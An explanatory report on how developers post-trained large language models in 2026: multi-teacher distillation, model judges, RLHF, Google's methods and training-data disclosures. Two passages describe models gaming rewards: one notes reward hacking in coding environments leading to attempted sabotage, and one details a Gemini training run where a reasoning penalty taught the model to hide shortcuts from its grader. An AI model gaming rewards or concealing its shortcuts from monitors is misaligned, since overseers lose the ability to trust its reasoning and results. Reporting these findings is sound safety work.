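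DeepSeek kept the specialists for its next model, which has up to 1.6 trillion parameters, but replaced the mixed stage. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than ten specialists now act as teachers, and the general model learns from the probabilities they assign to responses it writes itself. Xiaomi had published this kind of method in January 2026.

Lambert gives three reasons for the change. Training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Separate teams can build specialists in parallel, which suits a large company. And researchers had by then learned how to make this sort of distillation work. (Distillation means training one model on the outputs or probabilities of another.)

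### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Xiaomi described its method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). It works like this:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on example responses. This model is the student.
2. It trains a set of teachers, most of them with reinforcement learning on a single domain such as coding, search or safety. The student itself can also serve as a teacher where no specialist does better.
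3. The student writes a response to a prompt, and the system passes it to the teacher for that prompt's domain.
4. The teacher writes nothing. It calculates the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose.
5. Training makes a token more probable if the teacher rated it more likely than the student did, and less probable if the teacher rated it less likely.

The loss is the average, over text the student writes, of

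log [π_student(token) / π_teacher(token)],

which is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same form, with a reference model in the teacher's place, but here matching the other model is the goal.

In an invented example, the next word has three possibilities:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if the student picks it |
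|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.5 | 0.1 | log (0.1/0.5) = −1.61 |
| "but" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "wait" | 0.2 | 0.6 | log (0.6/0.2) = +1.10 |

If the student writes "so", training discourages it, and if it writes "wait", training encourages it. The advantages, weighted by how often the student picks each token, sum to −0.59, so the KL divergence at this point is 0.59. The divergence falls to zero when the two columns of probabilities match.

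A verifiable reward gives one number for a response that may contain tens of thousands of tokens, while a teacher model gives one for every token. The student model also learns from its own text, so it gets corrections in the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get from fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

Xiaomi also adds an ordinary reward:

advantage = log [π_teacher(token) / π_student(token)] + α × advantage from the outcome,

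where the last part can come from GRPO. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), which describes Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5, explains that this frees the student from the limits of any one teacher. Other developers leave it out. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with 250 billion parameters, the match to twelve teachers is the whole objective.

Xiaomi published results for 12 benchmarks, including these:

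| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp, searching the web | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student) | 86.2 |

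One student nearly matched or slightly beat separate specialists in mathematics, programming and software, which is strong evidence that the method can combine skills. Xiaomi overstates the result in saying that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, since the student finished below its best teacher on 4 of the 12. The two large shortfalls were in web search, where the best teacher came from supervised fine-tuning, and in creative writing, where no specialist had outperformed the initial student and the student then got worse.

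### What NVIDIA found difficult

NVIDIA used the same approach for a larger open-weight model and wrote more about its problems. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company first trained the student with verifiable rewards in all its environments at once. There were so many environments that each contributed only a few examples to a batch, and the model learned little from each. NVIDIA then trained more than ten teachers and distilled them into the student in two rounds, starting some of the second round's teachers from the improved student.

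The first problem was that the teams had built the teachers and the student in parallel, and many of the teachers had their own fine-tuning data, so their text differed from the student's. A teacher gives unreliable feedback on text unlike its own. On GDPval, a benchmark of office work, distillation alone raised the student's score only from 28.9 to 35.3, although the teacher scored 49.5. When NVIDIA lightly fine-tuned the student on data like the teacher's before distillation, the score reached 46.7.

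That step did not help everywhere. NVIDIA measured how much of the gap between student and teacher the whole process closed:

| Benchmark | Student before | Teacher | Student after two rounds | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
| GDPval, office work | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86% |
| BrowseComp, searching the web | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
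| IMOAnswerBench, mathematics | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 | 51% |
| HLE, expert questions | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

On Terminal Bench, the student outscored its teacher, perhaps because it had learned data-handling skills from the office work. On HLE, it learned little. NVIDIA's explanation is that the teacher can only score what the student writes. The reasoning teacher had trained on a large set of solutions by DeepSeek's V4 model, which the student had never seen. If the student almost never begins with the right approach, the teacher has nothing to reinforce. RLHF's optimal policy has the same limit, since a response with almost no probability under the initial model gains little.

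The developers also disagree about the loss. In the three-token example, Xiaomi's and NVIDIA's versions use only the token the student picked, so one sample might give −1.61 and the next +1.10. DeepSeek compares the whole column of probabilities each time. It says the sampled version is noisy and often makes training unstable. NVIDIA tried comparing whole distributions, or just the teacher's most likely tokens, and got consistently worse results on some agent tasks. It cautions that this may be specific to its setup.

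*MOPD* (2026), a separate study of the method, suggests that the answer depends on the teacher. When the teachers and the student had the same origin, sampled tokens and a comparison of the most likely tokens worked about equally well. When a stronger outside model replaced the mathematics teacher, the student's score on one benchmark fell from 51.5 to 45.6 with sampled tokens. With the comparison, training collapsed after about 18 steps, and the score fell from 51.8 to 0.9.

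NVIDIA did not test whether giving the teachers and the student the same initial fine-tuning would avoid the mismatch. For most agent tasks, it distilled one turn at a time because complete tasks vary so much in length that they delay training. It doesn't know whether training on complete tasks would work better.

### Where preferences remain

No program can check whether a reply is tactful or a story is good, so most developers of these models now use a language model as the judge.

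Xiaomi uses a strong model to score responses for helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics and reference answers. For V4, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a score, which it says need extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and gives robust scores, but it offers no figures. Moonshot AI had done something similar for Kimi K2 in 2025. K2 compared pairs of its own responses against rubrics, and Moonshot kept its judging accurate by also training the model on tasks with checkable answers.

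A model that judges its own answers may have the same biases when judging as when writing. If it favors long answers, for instance, it will both write them and reward them. Training on checkable tasks corrects a judge's mistakes about facts and logic, but it is less clear that it improves the judge's judgments on matters of taste.

NVIDIA has kept something much closer to classic RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning: verifiable rewards in many environments, then software engineering, then RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of conversation. Timbers cited the large gains reported for the RLHF stage when he questioned whether the field had dropped RLHF for good reasons.

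The reward model for such a stage also writes out its reasoning. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a Qwen model to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, score each one and rank them. The training data included HelpSteer3 and votes from Chatbot Arena, so human comparisons shaped the reward directly. NVIDIA cites earlier findings that reward models of this kind are harder to exploit than Bradley-Terry models.

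While working on Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA saw that larger policies increasingly found weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller than the policy. It therefore built a judge from the Ultra model and gave it more data. The judge can also follow written principles. After each round of RLHF, the team looked for weaknesses in the chat specialist and aimed new data at them, without retraining the judge. Building a larger judge fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models allow more optimization before quality falls. But in their experiments, larger policies over-optimized about as much as smaller ones, so their results would not have predicted NVIDIA's problem.

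NVIDIA also used RLHF in a second specialist. It combined preference training with automatic rewards for following instructions and admitting uncertainty, so that the model would not overfit to those tasks and lose general quality. Preference training limited the side effects of verifiable rewards, much as pre-training text had limited those of RLHF in InstructGPT.

The company continued this approach in its next generation of models. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, the company trained an "alignment teacher" mainly with RLHF, using newly collected preference data. This teacher supplied 30% of the first stage of distillation for the Super model, more than any other teacher. So at least one large developer was still investing in preference data in late 2026.

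Models can also earn verifiable rewards without solving the task. A software task gives the model a copy of a real project with a known bug, and the project's later history may contain the fix. To keep the model from copying it, NVIDIA deleted that history and blocked every command that could download it again. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models that learned to exploit such rewards in real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including attempted sabotage.

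### Recipes without this distillation

Other developers reached strong results by other routes. Lambert's summary on Interconnects includes three from 2026:

| Model | Developer | Post-training after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use, with distillation between stages |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | Three specialists trained with reinforcement learning, SFT on their outputs, then more reinforcement learning |
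| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | SFT on text, then reinforcement learning on text and images together |

The MAI-Thinking-1 recipe uses specialist models but combines them by training on their written solutions, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. Lambert considers it closer to the R1 recipe than to V4's. He says only that Kimi K2.5's developer doesn't mention the newer method.

These recipes, like R1 and its successors, use large-scale reinforcement learning on several kinds of task. Developers combine the resulting skills in different ways, and nobody has published a comparison of the main options using the same base model and the same amount of compute. The 2026 preference for multi-teacher distillation is therefore based on individual successes, and imitation may explain part of it. Solar Open 2's developers cite the recipes of Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA, so the four companies' use of the method is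 weaker evidence for it than four independent discoveries would be.

### Whether closed labs do the same

Lambert and Timbers use these reports to infer how leading labs build their models. This is reasonable because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also want one model that can reason, write code, act as an agent and hold a conversation, so they face the same conflicts between skills. They also have enough staff to build specialists in parallel. In its two post-mortems, OpenAI disclosed some of the same methods as the open recipes, such as combining several rewards and training one model on another's responses.

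Much of the open work depends on other developers' models, which is a reason to doubt that the leading labs train the same way. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used training examples generated by models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and OpenAI, and Timbers suspects that Chinese labs also learn from the leading closed models. A lab that already has the strongest model can't learn from a stronger one, so it must get difficult training data elsewhere, perhaps from human experts or its own specialist models.

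Closed labs also get more feedback from users. OpenAI can collect ratings from hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, while a developer sees few reactions from people who download its model and run it themselves. Human preferences could therefore matter more in a closed lab's training than in DeepSeek's, though they could matter less if the lab's models have become better judges than the people it can hire.

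The strength of the inference depends on the claim:

| Claim about closed labs | What developers have disclosed | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| They train on checkable tasks | OpenAI lists correctness among its rewards for GPT-4o | How much of a 2026 model's training this takes up |
| They still use preferences | OpenAI used ratings from users in 2025; in May 2026 Anthropic referred to a reward model "we use for RLHF" | How many of the judgments come from people |
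| They merge specialists through distillation | OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and the goblins describe no such step | Whether they do it at all |

Secondary sources add little. Zhang and colleagues, citing OpenAI, write that GPT-6 Astra incorporates advances in reinforcement learning, but they don't identify the rewards or explain how OpenAI combined them. The third claim is plausible for a lab with many teams, but it isn't a safe assumption, because Microsoft also trained specialists and chose a different way to merge them.

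## Google's Gemini and what disclosure rules reveal

Google publishes research on preference training and releases the open-weight Gemma models, but keeps its main models, Gemini, closed. It explains methods step by step in its research papers, while in its documents on Gemini it mostly names broad kinds of data and reward. Outsiders can also learn about closed models from summaries that EU law requires and from answers that researchers at Stanford University collect and score.

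### Two published methods

In *WARP*, published in June 2024, Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained several policies separately and averaged their parameters. Each round has three steps:

1. Each policy trains with a KL penalty, but the reference model is a running average of the policy's own recent parameters. The reference therefore improves during training.
2. The researchers merge the policies. A plain average would lose some of what they had learned, because two changes of equal size at right angles average to a change only 71% as large. WARP uses a spherical average, which keeps the full size.
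3. They move the merged model part of the way back to where the round began:

new parameters = start + η × (merged − start), with η between 0 and 1.

A larger η keeps more of the reward, and a smaller one keeps the model closer to its starting point. Developers can therefore adjust this trade-off after training, whereas β normally fixes it beforehand. The resulting model becomes the starting point for the next round. The method takes more compute than ordinary RLHF because each round needs several training runs.

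*BOND*, published a month later by Sessa and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling. A BOND policy aims to produce text as good as the best of N responses in a single attempt, which saves the cost of generating the others. If q is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response, best-of-N sampling multiplies that response's probability by about

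N × q^(N − 1).

With N = 16, the best response becomes 16 times as likely and a median one about 2,000 times less likely. Only the ranking of the responses matters, not the size of their scores. BOND can also work in small steps, since imitating the best of two responses four times in a row has the same target as imitating the best of 16. BOND does not remove the risk of over-optimization, because the ranking still comes from a reward model that may be flawed.

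According to Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3, the final reinforcement learning for those models used improved versions of BOND, WARP and WARM. WARM is an earlier method that averages reward models. The report is good evidence that this research reached a released model, though it doesn't explain the improvements.

### What Google says about training Gemini

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team, is the most informative document on Gemini's post-training. The training data included instructions paired with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. Google used the model itself to help check data quality for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. It also used more compute for reinforcement learning than before, and focused on verifiable and model-generated rewards.

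Google says these changes contributed to higher scores on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, so voters would be expected to prefer it about 67% of the time. Google also improved the base model and reported no ablation, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from post-training.

The report's section on safety goes further. Google calls its method reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, and the reward has two sources:

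- The Data Reward Model learns from people's judgments, often comparisons of several responses to the same prompt.
- The Critic is a language model that grades responses against written rubrics. It needs no new training data, so researchers can revise a rubric without collecting labels.

This combines a classic reward model with rules like those OpenAI used for GPT-4. In Google's automatic tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash broke safety policies on English text 12.7% less than Gemini 1.5 Flash but did 13.2% worse on helpfulness and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both measures, by 8.2% and 13.6%. Google had set out to reduce needless refusals. *Gemini 2.5* does not separate the effects of the Data Reward Model, the Critic and the other changes.

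Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is much shorter. It lists human-preference data in the post-training dataset, alongside instruction and reinforcement learning data, and names human and critic feedback among the safety measures. It says reinforcement learning could use problem-solving and theorem-proving data, but doesn't describe the rewards. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for training data. Anthropic's descriptions of its models' training had also become shorter by 2026.

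These accounts show that Google trained Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on human preferences. They don't give the number of comparisons, the size of the reward model, the relative weight of human and critic feedback, the strength of any KL penalty or the reinforcement learning algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues had published nearly all equivalent details for InstructGPT.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

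In October 2026, Google disclosed an unusually specific result about a reward that had gone wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

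| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty therefore made the reasoning look better while the behaviour probably got worse. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts then rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end, so the 61% fall may partly reflect shorter mentions.

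An invented example shows how a penalty can teach a model to hide its shortcuts. A shortcut earns 1 point, but the model loses 2 points if the grader notices it. The grader notices 90% of the shortcuts that the model discusses in its reasoning, but only 40% of those it doesn't mention. An honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and discusses it | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
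| Takes the shortcut without discussing it | 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.1 |

Training would favour the silent shortcut, even if the model had no intention to deceive anyone.

Google also examined a similar run in which the grader had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run. But Google found the effect in an existing small run that was not part of any production model, so the result does not show that Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts.

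In their post, Dragan and Popa cite this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. DeepSeek, by contrast, had trained R1 with a safety reward model that also scored the reasoning.

### Training summaries under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. According to *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the software library PyTorch, the summaries are meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights, so they should cover the data broadly rather than in technical detail.

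Because of that purpose, the template has sections for public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, data from users and synthetic data, but none for human judgments of a model's responses. It also has no question about rewards. A developer that wants to mention preference data has to put it in a general box or under "other sources".

The table compares Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

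| Kind of data | Place in the template | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | No section | "Human-preference data", in a general box | Not mentioned |
| Users' conversations | User data | Chats with Gemini Apps | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Users' ratings | No separate question | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Text written by models | Synthetic data | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed internal models | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed internal and third-party models |
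| Data made by staff or contractors | Other sources | Data from Google's "workforce" | Data from vendors and "experienced professionals" |

The most specific answer relevant to post-training is OpenAI's list of three models that generated synthetic data. The list confirms that the company trained GPT-6 Astra partly on the outputs of its earlier models, which is how goblins could pass from one model to the next. OpenAI adds that synthetic data may include examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety.

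Google's answer on other sources is probably the vaguest. Google defines these as "types of data that do not fit within the categories described above", then mentions datasets that it acquires or generates in its business, or gets directly from its workforce. This could cover preference comparisons, written examples or neither. OpenAI's answer in the same section is only a little clearer. OpenAI says that vendors help create data for "a wide variety of tasks", and gives the example of professionals who created data about office work. They may have written tasks, example responses or grading criteria.

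OpenAI's summary doesn't contain the words "preference", "reward" or "reinforcement". The template doesn't cover human preferences, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI stopped using them.

The answers about user data are also easy to misread. OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model, but had used interactions with its other products, which include ChatGPT. This is probably because nobody outside the company could use the model before its release, so conversations with earlier models count as data from other products. Neither company's answer distinguishes the text of a conversation from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That distinction mattered in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI had used ratings as a reward.

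Developers give the size of their training data on the template only in broad ranges. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text, the highest range. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 contained about 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly 0.01% of 10 trillion. A developer could therefore double its human comparisons, or stop using them, without changing the range it ticks.

Each summary also covers many versions. Google's covers a family from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and OpenAI's covers GPT-6 Astra and its later releases. Developers often change post-training between such versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the same broad description could remain accurate despite these changes.

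The law seems to have produced no new information about Gemini's use of human preferences. The sentence about them in Google's July 2026 summary is almost identical to one in the November 2025 model card. Google used it again, word for word, in the summary for Gemma 4, an open-weight model.

Google by default uses adults' activity in personal Gemini accounts to train AI models, and human reviewers read some of the chats, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), a news article that draws on Google's help pages. Users can switch this off, except for feedback they submit. Google can keep reviewed chats for up to three years. It doesn't say on those pages whether the reviewers' judgments train a reward model.

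### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asks more directly about human labour in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies.

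Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* covers Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the indicators closest to preference training:

| Indicator | Score | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of data from users | 0 | Withheld for security reasons |
| Main sources of new data made by people | 0 | Withheld for safety and security reasons |
| Instructions to those people | 0 | General guidelines for responsible sourcing |
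| Their pay, location and protections | 0 | The same guidelines, including pay above the local living wage |
| Sources of synthetic data | 1 | The Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.X families |
| Purpose of synthetic data | 1 | Prompts for safety training and responses for people to compare |
| Stages of training | 1 | Data filtering, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF |

Google scored points on Stanford CRFM's index for describing the process and its use of models, but none for describing its use of people. Most other labs also keep their labelling instructions private. The index is more useful than the EU template for learning about RLHF because it lists human preference annotations as data that developers should disclose.

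An incomplete answer can still earn a point. Google's list of stages includes only one kind of reinforcement learning, RLHF, although its technical report also describes training with verifiable rewards and training the model to think before it answers. The scoring can also be strict. Google lost the point for how it acquires data partly because it wrote "for example", which left open whether its list was complete.

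### Arguments over secrecy

Google told Stanford CRFM that it withheld details mainly for security, privacy and competitive reasons. It argued that detailed reporting gives attackers "a roadmap" to reconstruct, infer or manipulate the training data, and could also help them extract personal information. Google said that figures for compute and model size could give rivals an idea of its approach, and that the cost of building a model is highly confidential. In 2023, OpenAI had also cited competition and safety for leaving the training method and other details out of its GPT-4 report.

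The security argument is strongest for sources of data. Someone who knows which websites a developer trains on can plant text there, and someone who knows which vendor supplies its labellers can try to get hired. The argument is much weaker for dataset sizes and training settings, because an attacker gains little from learning that Google bought one million comparisons rather than ten million, or from knowing the strength of its KL penalty. Competition is a more convincing reason to hide those figures, since rivals could use them to avoid expensive experiments.

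The privacy risk depends on the kind of data. When Google tested whether Gemini 2.X models would reproduce passages from their training data, it found no personal information in the text they had memorized. That is somewhat reassuring about web pages, but the test used documents from the training corpus, so it doesn't settle the risk for preference data, which may include private conversations. Even if it does include them, a developer can publish how many conversations it used without publishing the conversations themselves.

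Critics reply that current disclosures are too vague to serve their purpose. The post *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* criticizes Google's two summaries for naming no datasets, which makes it hard for copyright holders to check whether Google used their work. OpenAI's summary names one, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Casper and colleagues made a different case for disclosure in 2023, based on safety. They wanted developers to disclose how they select and train the people who give feedback, what kind of feedback they collect, how they check its quality and how they fit the reward model. Outsiders could then look for the causes of a fault such as sycophancy before it reaches users. The EU template has no question on any of these details, and the Stanford index covers only some of them.

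Other companies' disclosures weaken the claim that such details must stay secret. Meta published the size of each weekly batch of comparisons for Llama 2, and DeepSeek published the number of steps for which it used learned rewards. But both companies were releasing open-weight models and could benefit when others built on their work. Google sells access to Gemini and has less to gain from helping others reproduce it. That gives it a commercial reason to keep its training recipe secret, but hardly explains why it won't say where its labellers live or what they earn.
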